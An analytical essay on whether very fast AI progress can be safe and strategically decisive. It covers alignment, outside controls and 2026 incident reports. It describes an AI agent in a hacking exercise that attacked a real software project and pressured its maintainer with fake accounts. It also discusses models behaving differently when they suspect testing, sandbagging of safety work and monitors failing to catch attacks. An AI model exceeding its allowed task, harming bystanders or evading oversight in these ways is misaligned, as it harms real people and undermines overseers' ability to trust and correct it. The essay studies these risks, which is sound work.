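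AI could help the leader destroy its rival's nuclear forces by finding submarines and mobile missiles, as Aschenbrenner expects. But Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to make such an attack reliable soon. The leader would have to find every submarine and launcher at almost the same moment, while its rival used decoys and countermeasures. The rival could also build more warheads or prepare to launch them at the first warning. Those responses would protect it but make accidental nuclear war more likely. They would work less well against a very fast takeoff, which might give the leader new weapons before its rival had time to respond.

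Nuclear weapons make a decisive strategic advantage much harder to get than a lasting lead. They do not stop the leading country from dominating world markets, hacking its rivals or selling them the AI their economies depend on. Even when the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, in the 1940s, it struggled to turn them into influence over smaller matters. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Most others would have to rely on an ally's promise of protection, and for many that ally would be the country leading in AI.

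## Could AI that advances very fast be safe?

A lead in AI is worth having only while the AI does what the leading country wants. The safe-and-decisive view therefore needs AI that could overwhelm a rival without endangering its owner. But people call AI systems safe for three quite different reasons:

- **Weakness.** The system could not do great harm even if it tried.
- **Alignment.** The system could do great harm, but it reliably pursues the aims its developers intend.
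- **Outside control.** The system may have bad aims, but monitoring, limited permissions and similar measures stop it from acting on them.

An AI that gives a country a decisive lead can't be too weak to be dangerous, because an AI that could defeat a foreign army could also do great harm at home. A program that designed better radar but could not plan or act by itself might be an exception. But Aschenbrenner and Davidson expect a decisive lead to come from AI that replaces huge numbers of researchers and workers, and such AI has to plan and act.

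An aligned AI remains safe for its owner as it becomes more powerful, even if it gives him a decisive lead over rivals. Restricting the system from outside might also work, since the owner, unlike a foreign army, decides which computers and machines it can reach. But those restrictions would have to hold against a system that could break through a major power's defences. The view that AI can be both safe and decisive therefore depends mainly on whether developers can align AI that is improving very fast.

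### What developers lose when progress speeds up

Alexander was pessimistic because he thought a fast takeoff would leave no time to correct one version of an AI before the next arrived. Alignment research does rely heavily on trial and error. Developers train a model, watch what it does, work out why it misbehaved and change the training. Working out why can be slow. On July 28, 2026, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed that AI agents they were testing had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they contained the problem within about an hour. But AISI (2026) did not publish its study of why the worst-behaved model had acted this way until October 23, 87 days later, and by then the model's maker had released newer ones. If AI were progressing ten times as fast, 87 days would bring as much progress as more than two years do now.

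*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, illustrates the wider problem by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this timeline, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. The paper also describes an equivalent scenario, in which technology advances at its usual speed but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

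The paper acknowledges that AI advisers might help people decide faster, but people would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do. It also argues that not everything depends on alignment, since countries might have to settle how to share power before aligned superintelligence existed.

### How fast progress might still leave time

AI can improve very fast without skipping any levels of capability, and the AI Futures Project expects it to. If that is right, developers will always have a slightly weaker system to study before they build the next. But suppose they need three months to find and correct a model's faults. At today's pace, they would finish three months behind the newest technology. If three years of progress happened in one, they would finish the equivalent of nine months behind, and if ten years happened in one, the equivalent of two and a half years behind.

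Those delays are serious, but much less so than Alexander's leap of a million levels in a night. Developers could avoid them by waiting for the checks before building the next model. Gradual progress therefore makes an otherwise impossible task possible, though expensive, and whether a company waits depends largely on its competitors. However, some abilities may appear suddenly even if average progress is smooth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own safety argument.

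AI can also do some of the checking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases after three models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude, the company's own AI, then reviewed. If a person needed five minutes for each, the review would have taken almost 400 people a year of full-time work.

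An earlier AI search was less successful. It covered about 141,000 records but missed a set that also involved internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth break-in only while gathering files for METR. Claude may also be a poor check on Claude, because it may have the same faults. A badly aligned AI might even do its safety work slightly worse on purpose. Anthropic includes this danger in its *Risk Report*, but thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. So AI can greatly speed up the search for known kinds of misbehaviour, but people still have to decide what counts as misbehaviour and whether to stop.

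A country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to wait, as Aschenbrenner proposes. At the present pace, the American lead of seven or eight months is long enough for two consecutive investigations the length of AISI's. That is enough time to correct a known fault. It is much less clear that it is enough to show that a new kind of system has no serious faults, because nobody yet knows what evidence would show that.

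### Are people who expect fast progress all pessimists?

Alexander wrote in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that everyone he knew who believed in fast takeoffs was a "doomer". His later colleague Daniel Kokotajlo fits this description. He told The New York Times in 2024 that there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity or do it catastrophic harm. But several other people expect extremely fast progress and think that it will probably go well:

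- **Dario Amodei** expects AI to compress decades of biological research into a few years. In September 2025 he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%.
- **Paul Christiano**, an alignment researcher, expects world output to double within four years and later within a single year. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover.
- **Leopold Aschenbrenner** thinks automated research could bring a decade of progress in AI methods within a year. He gives no overall probability of disaster but thinks people can solve alignment.

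Their reasons overlap. Christiano thinks a gradual acceleration gives people warnings and lets them use weaker AI to help align stronger AI. Aschenbrenner also wants to automate alignment research, and hopes early systems will reason in words people can read. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models if companies give them time.

Alexander's remark is therefore not true of everyone who expects very fast progress. It is more accurate for the takeoff he had in mind, in which an AI goes from slightly above human ability to godlike power overnight. Amodei, Christiano and Aschenbrenner all expect at least months in which to notice problems, and their optimism depends on having that time. Even so, a chance of disaster of more than one in five is much too high to say that alignment is not a problem.

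Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are far more confident. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They point out that developers can watch everything a model does, run it again from the same starting point and adjust its workings directly, none of which an employer can do with an employee. These are real advantages, and AISI relied on one of them when it reran the incident of July 2026. But developers who can adjust a model still have to work out which adjustment it needs.

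Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such probabilities. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, but there are no past AI takeovers to estimate from, so estimates vary enormously. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of nuclear war vary too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters also differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Governments still try to prevent nuclear war, and disagreement about AI is not a reason to treat its risk as zero. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 22% is a personal judgement, and that observing actual AI systems is a better way to make progress.

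### METR's review of Anthropic's models

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Its argument that the risk is still low relies on all three kinds of safety:

| Kind of safety | What Anthropic claims |
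|---|---|
| Weakness | Its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harmful things secretly |
| Alignment | The misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and severe hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely |
| Outside control | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about, and are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from severe hidden misalignment |

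Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, and less because of its alignment training and safeguards. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

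The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

An example with invented numbers shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model can cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it is misaligned enough to try, and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15%. If its successor can certainly cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises twentyfold to 3%. If the successor is also better at getting past safeguards, so that they fail 90% of the time, the risk is 9%. In both cases, the risk rises without developers making any new mistakes in training.

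### The model that attacked a real software project

AISI's incident began with a common security exercise in which an AI agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with several models, and in ten runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

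In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and then reran the task in a simulation from just before the attack. In separate runs, they asked the model about the situation.

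After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not part of the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. A direct instruction in its notes not to attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This result bears on Garfinkel's question of why human preferences should be harder for AI to learn than faces. Mythos 5 had learned enough about human preferences to give the right answer, but it did not act on that answer. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning". When they asked the models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that he was simulated. They think the bias probably comes from training that rewards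 completing tasks. Completing tasks is a much narrower aim than the long-term, large-scale goals that Ngo was least sure AIs would have, but it was still enough to lead the model to attack a stranger.

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI (the GPT models) through 100 simulated scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not attack |
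|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 got the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable version might attack. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it should not attack, which looks like alignment.

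Anthropic's newer models also recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that somebody might be testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The study therefore cannot show whether the newer models are better aligned or only behave better when they suspect a test. It may also make GPT-6 Astra look less safe than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might be more careful with a real target. All the scenarios were hacking exercises, so they are weak evidence about how these models behave in other work.

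### What each side can claim

People who think advanced AI will be a revolution that is hard to align can point out that more capable models misbehaved more. Attempted attacks rose from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra, and from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues think weaker models may have attacked less partly because they lacked the skill, which fits METR's reason for thinking the risk was low. If models are also getting better at recognising tests, developers are losing their main way of finding out whether alignment has worked. That would be a problem however fast AI advanced, but faster progress would make it worse.

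The way the incident happened and ended supports the ordinary-technology view. People gave a hacking agent internet access, turned off its safeguards and then stopped it before it did any harm. In the four other break-ins Anthropic found, people had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, then connected them to the internet by mistake. All four happened in one outside company's tests, and the scan of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Better security would have prevented all of these incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its security too, but also motivated reasoning and its models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

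The fall from 60% with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1 is the most encouraging result for the safe-and-decisive view. If the improvement is real, developers can correct a serious fault within one version, and fast progress might bring fast corrections. But this would show that alignment is a problem developers can solve with effort. It does not support Andreessen's claim that there is no problem, because somebody had to find the fault and decide to fix it.

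### Can outside checks replace alignment?

In a joint statement in Asterisk, both main camps predicted that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests would not reveal. A year later, this prediction looks right. Both camps therefore want outside checks, but disagree about whether these will still work once AI is far more capable than people.

The AI Futures Project objects that ordinary computer security depends on assumptions that would fail against a superintelligence. A company knows that its spam filter is not plotting against it. It can assume that no hacker will spend a government's resources on attacking it in particular. And a hacker who gets away with a crime still lives under laws and police that he cannot overthrow. Against a hostile superintelligence, a defender could not be sure which of its own systems it could trust, and a single defeat might be permanent.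 Outside checks can still give defenders time, and in the project's scenario humanity survives partly because a mediocre control system lasts just long enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that alignment alone cannot make AI safe either. A model that had to judge whether each request was safe would need to know a great deal about the user, including private information. Giving it that information would go against the principle of limited permissions and create a new target for thieves. They also expect people to keep inventing better controls as AI improves. Their answer is convincing about misuse, but on a hostile superintelligence they rely mostly on their argument that people can stop AI from gaining that much power.

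The events of 2026 suggest that some checks are much more robust than others. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar attack by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable. AISI's security staff caught the attack in their own case by noticing unusual data transfers, which did not depend on the model's reasoning. Such a check could keep working even if models became very good at justifying their actions, though a more capable system might also learn to leave fewer traces.

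Checks also reduce what an AI can do for its owner. AISI no longer gives AIs internet access by default in its hacking tests, which makes the tests safer but less realistic. A government seeking a decisive lead would face the same trade-off on a far larger scale. To turn its AI's ideas into power before a rival caught up, it would want the AI to run laboratories, factories and weapons with little delay for human approval. Outside controls would deny the AI those permissions, so the faster a country tried to use its lead, the more it would have to rely on alignment.
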